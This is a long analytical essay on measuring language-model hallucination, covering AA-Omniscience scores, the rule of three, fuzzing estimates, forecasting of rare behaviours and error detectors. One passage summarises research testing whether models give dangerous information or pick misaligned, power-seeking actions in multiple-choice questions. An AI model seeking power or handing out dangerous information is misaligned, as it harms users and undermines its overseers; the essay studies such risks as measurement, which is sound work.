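In early November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is 24% of its right and wrong answers combined, and 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, or about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

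Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so that score was at most 46 and its accuracy was at most about 48%. It therefore gave between 2 and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and declined or only partly answered at least half.

The current version has 3,000 questions, so random variation in the choice of questions gives Fable 5.1's 22% error rate a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points and Carbon's 5% error rate one of about 0.4. These margins apply to further questions made in the same way. A single topic has about 70 questions on average, so an error rate of 22% on one topic would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

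Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed this figure to 2% within three hours, and changed the figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. The benchmark's unusual denominator explains only part of the gap. Even with an accuracy of 68%, like Fable 5.1's, Astra would have answered about 16% of all questions wrongly, so most of the difference must come from the questions, the grading or the test conditions.

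The choice of penalty matters a good deal when the two leading models are so different. The table applies other penalties to the same answers:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (the one used) | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only when the target is below about 35%. At a target of 90%, which suits someone for whom a wrong answer would be very harmful, such as a pharmacist checking a dose, it would score lower than a model that never answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because either might have abstained more if it had been told that a wrong answer would lose nine points.

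### Knowing more and abstaining better

A model can give fewer wrong answers by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it can't answer, and the results suggest that these abilities are largely separate. All the models in the next table took the original version of the test. Right and wrong answers are given per 100 questions, and all figures are rounded, so small differences between rows mean little.

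| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many correctly as either, but made far fewer errors than both because it abstained so often. The earlier SimpleQA results show the same pattern. gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had similar accuracies on SimpleQA, 22% and 24%, but this benchmark's formula would give them hallucination rates of 33% and 99%.

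A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, even if it knew none of the answers. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

The table also shows why the hallucination rate is a poor guide to how often a user will see an error. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave almost the same number of wrong answers, 22 and 24 per 100 questions, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%. Fable 5.1's rate is higher because the denominator excludes correct answers, and it answered far more questions correctly.

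Learning new facts can even raise the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gives 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones, abstains on 10 questions, and then learns the answers to those 10. It makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 100%, because the questions it fails to get right no longer include any abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, and gives 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Learning the ten facts would therefore lower the model's combined score on these two parts from 8.4 points to 7.8.

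Newer models give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The best net score on the original test rose from 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and then to about 43 for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. About four fifths of the gain from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 came from more right answers, and the rest came from fewer wrong ones. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came mostly from fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis describes the gain in accuracy as modest, but the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 40%.

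Fable 5.1 did not improve on Fable 5's net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the newer model attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its greater knowledge and readiness to guess cancelled out. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which offset each other when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. A user who can't tell the new right answers from the new wrong ones may well consider the newer model worse.

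Scores for the Fable models include some answers from an older Claude model, because Anthropic's system redirects requests flagged by its safety filters. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the whole index, mostly on scientific questions. Including these answers is reasonable because a user of the service would get the same mixture, but they are little evidence of what Fable itself knows.

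Overall scores also don't show how models' performance differs between subjects. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

### How the choice of hard questions changes the rate

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that most models had mastered, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version, which the company attributes to the change in questions.

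An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model takes a test of 6,000 questions, of which 2,500 are easy enough that it gets them all right. On the other 3,500, it gives 1,400 right answers and 1,400 wrong ones and abstains 700 times. The tester then removes the easy questions:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 6,000 | 65% | 23% | 42 | 67% |
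| The 3,500 hard ones | 40% | 40% | 0 | 67% |

The same model's share of wrong answers went from 23% to 40% because the set of questions changed. This share depends on the questions as well as the model, so Fable 5.1's 22 wrong answers per 100 partly reflect how many easy questions Artificial Analysis decided to keep.

The hallucination rate stays at 67% because questions the model gets right appear in neither its numerator nor its denominator. This makes it better than the share of wrong answers for comparing results from an easier test with those from a harder one. The rate stays exactly the same only if the model got every removed question right. Dropping questions on which the model abstained, or adding ones designed to mislead it, would change the rate.

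Filtering by difficulty can also treat models unequally. Suppose two models each independently know the answers to 60% of a pool of questions, and the tester keeps only the questions that the first model missed. The first model will then score 0% and the second 60%, although both know the same amount. Real models know many of the same facts, so the actual bias is likely to be much smaller. Still, Jackson and colleagues used models from 2025 to make the original set hard, which may have given later models a slight advantage over the 2025 models.

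Third, removing easy questions increases the share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. If 60 of 6,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, no model will appear to master them, so they will remain after the tester removes the 3,000 easiest questions, and their share will double from 1% to 2%. A model that knows the correct answers will be marked wrong on each of them. This hardly matters for a model with 22 wrong answers per 100, but it could account for a large part of Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers, which number about 5 per 100. Artificial Analysis corrected errors in version 1.1, which should have reduced the problem.

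Fable 5.1 was an exception to the general decline. Its accuracy was 67.2% on the original questions and 68% on the new ones, and its net score rose from about 43 to 46. For this model, the corrections, the new questions or a change of grader must have offset the loss of easy questions.

### What the score says about rarer facts

We can't tell from the AA-Omniscience scores whether errors become more common as facts become rarer, because Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by subject, programming language and model size, but not by how often the facts appear in training text. The questions are obscure by everyday standards, since hardly anyone will ever ask about the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*. But Jackson and colleagues selected facts for being well documented and hard, and a hard question isn't necessarily about a rare fact. For example, a question about which version of a program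 introduced a feature may be hard because the model has seen dozens of similar version numbers.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on which questions from the same pool a model gets. However, the agreement may partly result from how the public questions were chosen. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues selected them so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set.

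The two sets are equally rare, so their agreement is not evidence about facts outside the pool. Even a high correlation with a set of rarer facts would not show that the benchmark gives the right error rate for them. If every model's error rate were exactly twice as high on rare facts as on the benchmark, the two rates would correlate perfectly, but the benchmark would understate the error rate on rare facts by half.

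One could try to extrapolate from the hallucination rate (H) to rarer facts, where accuracy (A) is lower. The share of wrong answers is H(1−A). If accuracy fell to 10% and the hallucination rate stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would give 62 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon would give 10. The gap would grow from 17 wrong answers to 52, so how often a model abstains matters far more on rare facts than on common ones.

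The assumption that the hallucination rate stays the same is weak. The rate might fall, because models may decline to answer more often when a name is unfamiliar than when they lack a detail about a familiar one. It might also rise, as overconfidence did in the tests on rare diseases. The extrapolated figures are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds. A better test would group the questions by document counts in an open corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did with TriviaQA, and calculate the hallucination rate for each group.

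Results look much more reassuring in Martin Monperrus's test on his own biography, which had no filter for difficulty. Thirteen models made no errors, and Grok 4's nine errors at least fit with its 39 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience. But a model that writes a biography can choose what to include. It can leave out a date it is unsure of, such as when Monperrus finished his doctorate, and nobody will notice that it has abstained. Each AA-Omniscience question is about one particular fact, so the model must either answer or openly decline. A biography without errors is good evidence that a model won't volunteer false claims about a little-known person, but weaker evidence about what it will do when a user asks for a specific date.

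## What software tests and small evaluations say about failures not yet seen

Thirteen models wrote Martin Monperrus's biography without making an error. A result like this can put an upper limit on a model's error rate, and the limit depends on how many independent trials the tester ran. But it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Software engineers have faced the same problem for decades, because a program can pass every test and still contain bugs.

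### How much a test without errors proves

Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to a random question with probability p. The chance that it makes no such error on n independent questions is (1−p)^n. If p is large enough, this chance is below 5%, so a tester who sees no errors in n questions can reject that value of p. The largest value that remains is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

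If a model answers n questions without a confident wrong answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on R_t, the share of questions that get such an answer, is about 3/n. The limit is 1% after 300 questions and 0.3% after 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

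The bound applies only to the mix of questions the tester sampled. If 50 of the 1,000 questions concerned rare facts, the bound for rare facts is 3/50, or 6%, even though the overall bound is 0.3%.

A tester needs three million answers, all of them right, to show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one confident error per million questions. At one minute per answer, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers checked, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million answers in total. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would make about 1,000 confident errors each day.

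### Program behaviours as species

Software testers can run far more trials with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", treats each input as an animal caught in the wild and the program's behaviour on that input as the animal's species. One way to define the behaviour is by the program's path, roughly the sequence of steps it takes.

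In the main example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. A second tool, AddressSanitizer, made the program crash whenever it detected a memory error. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of paths seen once by the number of inputs, which gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input takes a new path.

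An input can take a new path without causing an error, or cause an error on a path that earlier inputs took without one. For example, thousands of images might take one path safely before another image on that path overflows the memory. Böhme therefore defines a species as a path paired with whether the program crashed. Since no input has crashed the program, every pair with a crash is still unseen, and the singletons are the same as before. The chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the total probability of all unseen pairs, whose Good–Turing estimate is f₁/n.

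Böhme (2018) argues in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the statistical method can estimate how often untested behaviour will occur without assuming that a program's behaviour is continuous. The method does not predict what the program will do in those cases. Böhme is replying to Rushby, who argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may behave very differently on two almost identical inputs.

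The rule of three applies to the same data, and it gives a much lower limit:

| Time | Inputs without a crash | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate | Rule of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7.0 in a million | 0.05 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

Böhme argues that counting species gives more accurate estimates than counting only failures, because it uses more information about what the inputs did. For the risk of a crash, however, the rule of three gives a tighter bound whenever there are more than three singletons. Both methods require independent inputs, every one of which must be checked. The species count is more useful for deciding whether to keep testing, since it shows how quickly the program is still producing new behaviour. But when there are no singletons, the Good–Turing estimate is zero however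 small the sample, a problem the rule of three avoids.

The estimate f₁/n is an upper bound only on average, which is a much weaker guarantee than the rule of three's 95% confidence. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 reports, the estimated probability of meeting an unseen bug averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples, and in only 57% with 50 reports.

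Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose sampling bugs from the people who use the software instead of from a fuzzer. A fuzzer's estimate applies to the inputs it generates, which may be nothing like what users do. If every report is a real user's encounter with a bug, f₁/n instead estimates the chance that the next user meets a bug nobody has found. Public bug lists are unsuitable because they usually record each bug once, however many people met it. The researchers suggest using automatic crash reports, though they tested the method only on simulated data. Language models have no comparable automatic report for a wrong fact.

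### When the tester adapts the inputs

Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. The estimated risk of new behaviour varied by at least a factor of 1,000 between programs, but runs on the same program agreed to within a factor of about ten. This is good evidence that the estimates are repeatable, but weaker evidence that the upper bound holds, because the experiments did not compare the estimates with a known error rate.

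Böhme also used Chao's formula to estimate the total number of paths. For four programs, the estimate after 12 hours was within 10% of the estimate after 100 hours. For the other two, it took 48 hours to get that close. In one program, libxml2, AFL had found about 7,700 paths after 100 hours and about 10,800 after 800 hours.

Part of the error comes from how AFL chooses inputs. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and makes small changes to it, which often reach more new code nearby. The probabilities therefore change during the test, although the Good–Turing estimator assumes that they stay fixed. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, then rose suddenly and was 4,944 by the twelfth. Programs often have code that runs only if a file starts with a particular sequence of bytes, so one lucky input can give AFL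 access to a large region of code that earlier inputs could not reach.

The chance of finding a particular error can rise during a fuzzing test, which biases the estimate. Böhme expects this bias to fade as discoveries become rarer, and the later estimates were more accurate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) developed estimators that allow for it. The rule of three has the same problem, because millions of early inputs without a crash are poor evidence of safety if the fuzzer has since become much better at reaching the faulty code. The guided searches for confident errors described earlier also adapt, so neither bound applies to their results.

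A further complication is that one input can reveal several new things at once. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a bug is at most the chance of reaching new code, which is at most the expected number of new pieces of code per input. A language model's answer can similarly contain several new false claims. If one answer in 100 contains ten new false claims and the others contain none, there are 0.1 new false claims per answer, but only 1% of answers contain any.

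### Why wrong answers are harder to count than crashes

The fuzzer AFL could test over 100 million inputs in a day because AddressSanitizer checks each one automatically. But when a model gives someone's birthday, a wrong date looks just like a right one, so every answer has to be checked against the true date.

Checking one example of each species would save work if the members of a species were either all right or all wrong. For facts, this would mean treating each question as a species and assuming the model always answers it the same way. If every answer checked so far is right, errors can then occur only on questions that have not yet come up, and the Good–Turing estimate applies.

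The saving is small when most facts are rare. The first section's illustrative list has one million facts, with popularity proportional to 1/rank. One million random questions would cover about 217,000 different facts, so the tester would check that many answers instead of a million. But about 15% of the questions would be singletons, so the limit on the error rate would be about 15% even if every answer were right. Checking only 1,000 random answers and finding no errors gives a limit of 0.3%.

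Grouping questions by topic would reduce the number of singletons, but a model could then answer some questions in a group correctly and others incorrectly. For example, it can give the right birthday for one mayor and make one up for another.

Böhme acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the errors that the checking tool recognises. The rule of three can include this limitation. Suppose the checker catches each error with probability d and never flags a right answer. The chance that a question leads to a flagged error is then dp, so if none of n answers has a flag,

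$$dp\le\frac3n,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p\le\frac{3}{dn}.$$

| Share of errors the checker catches | Limit after 1,000 answers without a flag | Answers needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.30% | 3 million |
| 80% | 0.38% | 3.75 million |
| 50% | 0.60% | 6 million |
| 10% | 3.0% | 30 million |

A checker that catches half of the errors only doubles the limit, but d is hard to know for the errors the model actually makes. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors on common facts and 20% on rare ones, and 93% of the model's errors concern rare facts, as in the example in the first section. The checker then catches only about 25% of all errors. After 1,000 answers without a flag, the correct limit is 1.2%, but a tester who had measured the checker on common facts would report 0.33%.

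Some errors may be impossible for a checker to catch. If the checker is a second language model that learned the same false birthday, it will accept that answer every time. More samples don't help, because the bound doesn't apply to errors for which d is zero, and these could make up any share of the answers that pass.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether a failure occurred doesn't show how likely the failure was. Language models choose words partly at random, so a query that got a safe response once may get a harmful one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small probabilities of such harmful responses to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested.

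A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. This probability is very low for most queries in a sample, but a larger sample will usually contain queries with a higher probability than any seen so far. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, describes how this maximum tends to grow with sample size.

Their method converts each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest scores. For each of these, it records the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

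$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}\ge\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The line has a negative slope because high scores are rare. Extending it to a share of 1/n gives the predicted highest score among n queries. In terms of the original probability, the prediction has the form

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a quarter again, the predicted maximum p is 0.56% for 10,000 queries, 2.1% for 100,000 and 5.4% for a million.

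Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the maximum probability, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The third is the most relevant to confident errors. If the behaviour is a wrong answer and the threshold is 90%, it is the share of questions that the model gets wrong more than 90% of the time.

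The experiments tested whether models gave dangerous information when asked for it and whether they chose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. In the main tests on dangerous information, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the maximum probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to the whole sample.

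| Forecast for requests for dangerous information | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The factors are calculated from average absolute errors in the base-10 logarithm, so they show the typical error, and individual errors can be larger. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate than the table's first row suggests, with 86% within a factor of ten of the true maximum. Accuracy also varied between behaviours. For the misaligned choices, the average logarithmic error in the maximum was 0.06, or a factor of about 1.15, partly because many of the probabilities were already high in the sample.

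The better method underestimated the maximum in 34% of the main tests, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even 34% is too high for someone who needs a reliable upper bound. The forecasts are useful estimates of how risk grows, but they are neither upper nor lower bounds.

For most of the tests on dangerous information, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful response, which they could calculate without sampling. This misses other responses with the same meaning. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses per query and checked each for a key term. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and were right 75% of the time about whether the maximum would exceed 50%.

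Jones and colleagues note that their forecasts depend on just ten queries, so they can change considerably from one sample to another, and the sample may be too small to show the true shape of the tail. They also note that later queries must come from the same distribution as the sample, a condition that fails if users change what they ask. The largest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold, much less than going from a small evaluation to billions of queries.

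The forecast works only if the riskiest queries in the sample and the riskier ones outside it belong to the same smooth tail. This assumption matters most for rare facts. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a small topic on which the model is almost always wrong. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing the topic. If it does, the ten highest scores all come from other subjects, and the fitted line contains no information about this one. The next 100,000 questions will still include about ten on it. In fuzzing terms, the topic is like code that a program runs only after reading a particular sequence of bytes.

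A tester who already has a sample of rare facts also has less need for such a forecast. Even a leading model gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, so a hundred questions are enough to reveal errors. Getting a representative sample of rare questions with known answers is harder, and the forecasting method needs that sample too.

### How fast new types of failure appear

Developers might worry less about unseen errors if almost all of them belonged to a few familiar types. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose that within one fixed application, such as reviewing contracts under a single country's law, the number of failure types grows only logarithmically. After T observed failures, the number of types seen is at most

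$$A+\sigma\ln T,$$

up to a ceiling set by the application. They fix the task, the users, the sources and the standard for judging answers, because a change in any of these can produce new types. They do not make the same claim about open-ended use, where they say new types can appear without limit.

The main evidence is ErrorAtlas, a catalogue that sorts at least 10,000 failures by 83 models into 17 categories. With A set to zero, this gives σ = 17/ln 10,000, or about 1.85. Two other catalogues, for programming and mathematics, give σ values between about 0.9 and 1.6. If σ is 1.85 and the actual number of types follows the formula closely, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many.

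Arbuzov and colleagues call the logarithmic law a postulate. They point out that if failure types follow Zipf's law, as words in a text roughly do, the number of types should grow as a power of T, which is much faster. One total per catalogue cannot distinguish the two. Both curves below pass through 17 types at 10,000 failures:

| Observed failures | Types under logarithmic growth | Types under power-law growth |
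|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 million | 26 | 70 |
| 100 million | 34 | 289 |

Researchers could decide between the two laws by taking random subsets of the failures from one application and plotting the number of failure types against subset size. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had published such a plot for any catalogue of language-model errors. Until someone does, the evidence is compatible with either law.

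Counting the failure types that appear exactly once gives a quick but partial test of whether the number of types grows logarithmically or as a power law. A random sample of 10,000 failures should contain about two such types under logarithmic growth and about five under the power law. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is tiny in both cases, at 0.02% or 0.05%, even though the long-run totals differ greatly. A published catalogue may not show which pattern holds, because very small categories may have been merged into larger ones.

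The number of types also depends on how finely they are divided. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text items by the words they share. Under a strict standard for similarity, nearly every item formed its own group, and the number of possible groups seemed unlimited. Under a looser standard, the same data gave estimated totals of about 191 groups for one benchmark and 550 for another. Seventeen categories of failure could likewise become hundreds if they were sorted more finely.

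Even a complete catalogue of error types would not bound R_t. A single entry, such as "states a false fact", can cover millions of different wrong answers, and a model can keep making errors of that type long after the catalogue has stopped growing.

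## Whether error detectors work as well on rare facts as on benchmarks

A company that cannot check every answer can run an error detector on all of them and warn users about the ones it flags, but users get no warning about the errors it misses. Researchers mostly measure detection rates on benchmarks that mix common and rare facts. A detector could do well on such a benchmark and still miss most errors about little-known people or rare diseases.

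### The main kinds of detector

The simplest detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, so it misses every error with confidence above it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that detectors based on uncertainty gave higher warning scores to hedged answers than to confident falsehoods. Uncertainty expressed in words was the best signal for detecting hedged answers and the worst for detecting confident falsehoods.

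A second kind of detector asks the same question several times and flags answers that vary. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) asked four models each question three times and studied the questions that a model got wrong every time. One model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Disagreement between the answers separated varied errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80–0.96, where 0.5 is chance. For errors that the model mostly repeated, the AUROC was only 0.34–0.55.

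Part of this gap is circular, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they measured variation in other ways, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but varied errors were still easier to detect for every model and dataset.

A detector's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of errors that the model repeats. On the PopQA benchmark, that share was 65% for the model LLaDA and 16% for the model Dream. For LLaDA, the detector's AUROC was 0.52 on repeated errors and 0.92 on varied ones, a weighted average of 0.66. If 90% of LLaDA's errors on rare facts were repeats and nothing else changed, the average would drop to 0.56.

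A third kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model had 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had 0.71.

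Probes can also catch some repeated errors. Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on how LLaDA and Dream settled on the words of a single answer, and it detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.60–0.79.

Finally, a second language model can act as a judge. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave four models source passages, a question and another model's response, and asked whether the sources supported everything in the response. The judges' AUROCs were 0.42–0.73, while probes on the same models scored 0.88–0.89. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to stronger judges.

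### What a single score can hide

*OpenHalDet* (2026) compares 16 detectors, using AUROC as its main measure. AUROC only compares the scores of wrong answers with those of right ones, so it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong or where a company sets the threshold for a warning.

Other measures do depend on these. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, and F1 combines precision with the detection rate. If a share ε of answers are wrong, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate on right answers is f, then

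$$\text{precision}=\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon d+(1-\varepsilon)f},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon(1+d)+(1-\varepsilon)f}.$$

The table applies one detector, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, to models with different error rates:

| Answers that are wrong | Precision | F1 | Missed errors per 100 answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.59 | 2 |
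| 30% | 77% | 0.79 | 6 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 | 10 |

F1 rises down the table even though the detector stays the same and misses more errors. A tester who compared F1 on common and rare facts could mistakenly conclude that the detector works better on the rare ones, because the model gets more of them wrong. *HalluEntity* (2025) reports the area under the precision–recall curve alongside AUROC to give more weight to false alarms, but this area also changes with the error rate.

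Rathmayr and colleagues' results show this effect in real data. They tested their probes on 2,700 responses from six models, and 35% of the responses contained something the sources didn't support. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.76. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which contained errors, F1 fell to 0.40.

The lower error rate explains only part of this fall. If precision and the detection rate were equal in the full test, it alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.52. The probe was also worse at distinguishing right from wrong responses for these two models, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 compared with 0.89 overall.

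The overall AUROC is somewhat misleading. It was 0.89 for all the responses together, but the average for the six models taken separately was 0.86. When error rates differ between models, a detector can raise its overall AUROC by recognising which model wrote a response.

The same can happen with rare facts. Suppose that 80% of questions concern common facts, which a model gets wrong 2% of the time, and 20% concern rare facts, which it gets wrong 30% of the time. A detector that gives every rare question the same high warning score and every common question the same low one can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group, so its AUROC in each group is 0.5. But its AUROC on all questions together is 0.82, because 79% of the wrong answers concern rare facts and 85% of the right ones concern common facts.

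Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found something very similar in RAGTruth, the published benchmark that Rathmayr and colleagues also used. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, and in about half of its summaries and answers to questions. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the best published detector in their comparison.

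### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A company that trains a detector on a benchmark will use it on questions that differ from the benchmark in many ways. Dubanowska and colleagues took five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama-2-7B, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing, even though both collections require a model to work from a supplied text.

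Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a possible explanation. They gave three language models prepared right and wrong answers from three datasets and recorded the models' activations. Subtracting the average activation for right answers from the average for wrong ones gives a direction, and most of what a probe detects lies along it. When they removed this direction, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.50.

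The directions for different datasets had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For one model, a probe trained on one dataset and then given 500 labelled examples from another reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on the second dataset, while a probe trained on the second dataset from the start reached 0.93. In a small pilot, the direction found from prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.48 on answers the model wrote itself.

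This might be less of a problem for rare facts than it sounds. Lee and colleagues also split one dataset into two halves with different categories of question, and the directions for the halves had a similarity of 0.85. Questions about the birthdays of famous and obscure people may be similar enough for one probe to work on both, but none of these tests compared common facts with rare ones.

Obeso and colleagues found that their probes transferred much better. A probe trained on one model's answers could detect invented entities in the answers of other models. Probes trained on long texts also worked well on short trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers did not work well on long texts. The probes detected wrong answers to mathematics problems too, although they had not been trained to do so.

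These results show that probes can learn more than the quirks of one dataset. They are weaker evidence about obscure facts, because the training prompts included questions about famous people and landmark court cases. The labels could also be less reliable for obscure facts. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to check each entity, and counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little information to decide. A correct name that appears on almost no web pages could therefore count as an error, and a probe trained on such labels might learn to flag obscure names instead of false ones.

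Detectors can also mark too few words when errors are more common than in their training data, and too many when errors are rarer. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 texts from six kinds of task and measured how well each method marked the wrong words. One detector was trained on RAGTruth summaries, in which few words are wrong. Its F1 was 0.84 on other RAGTruth summaries, but it marked too few words in a collection where 47% were wrong, and its F1 there was 0.36. Another detector was trained on texts, 96% of which contained errors. It marked too many words where errors were rare, and its F1 on one such set was 0.07.

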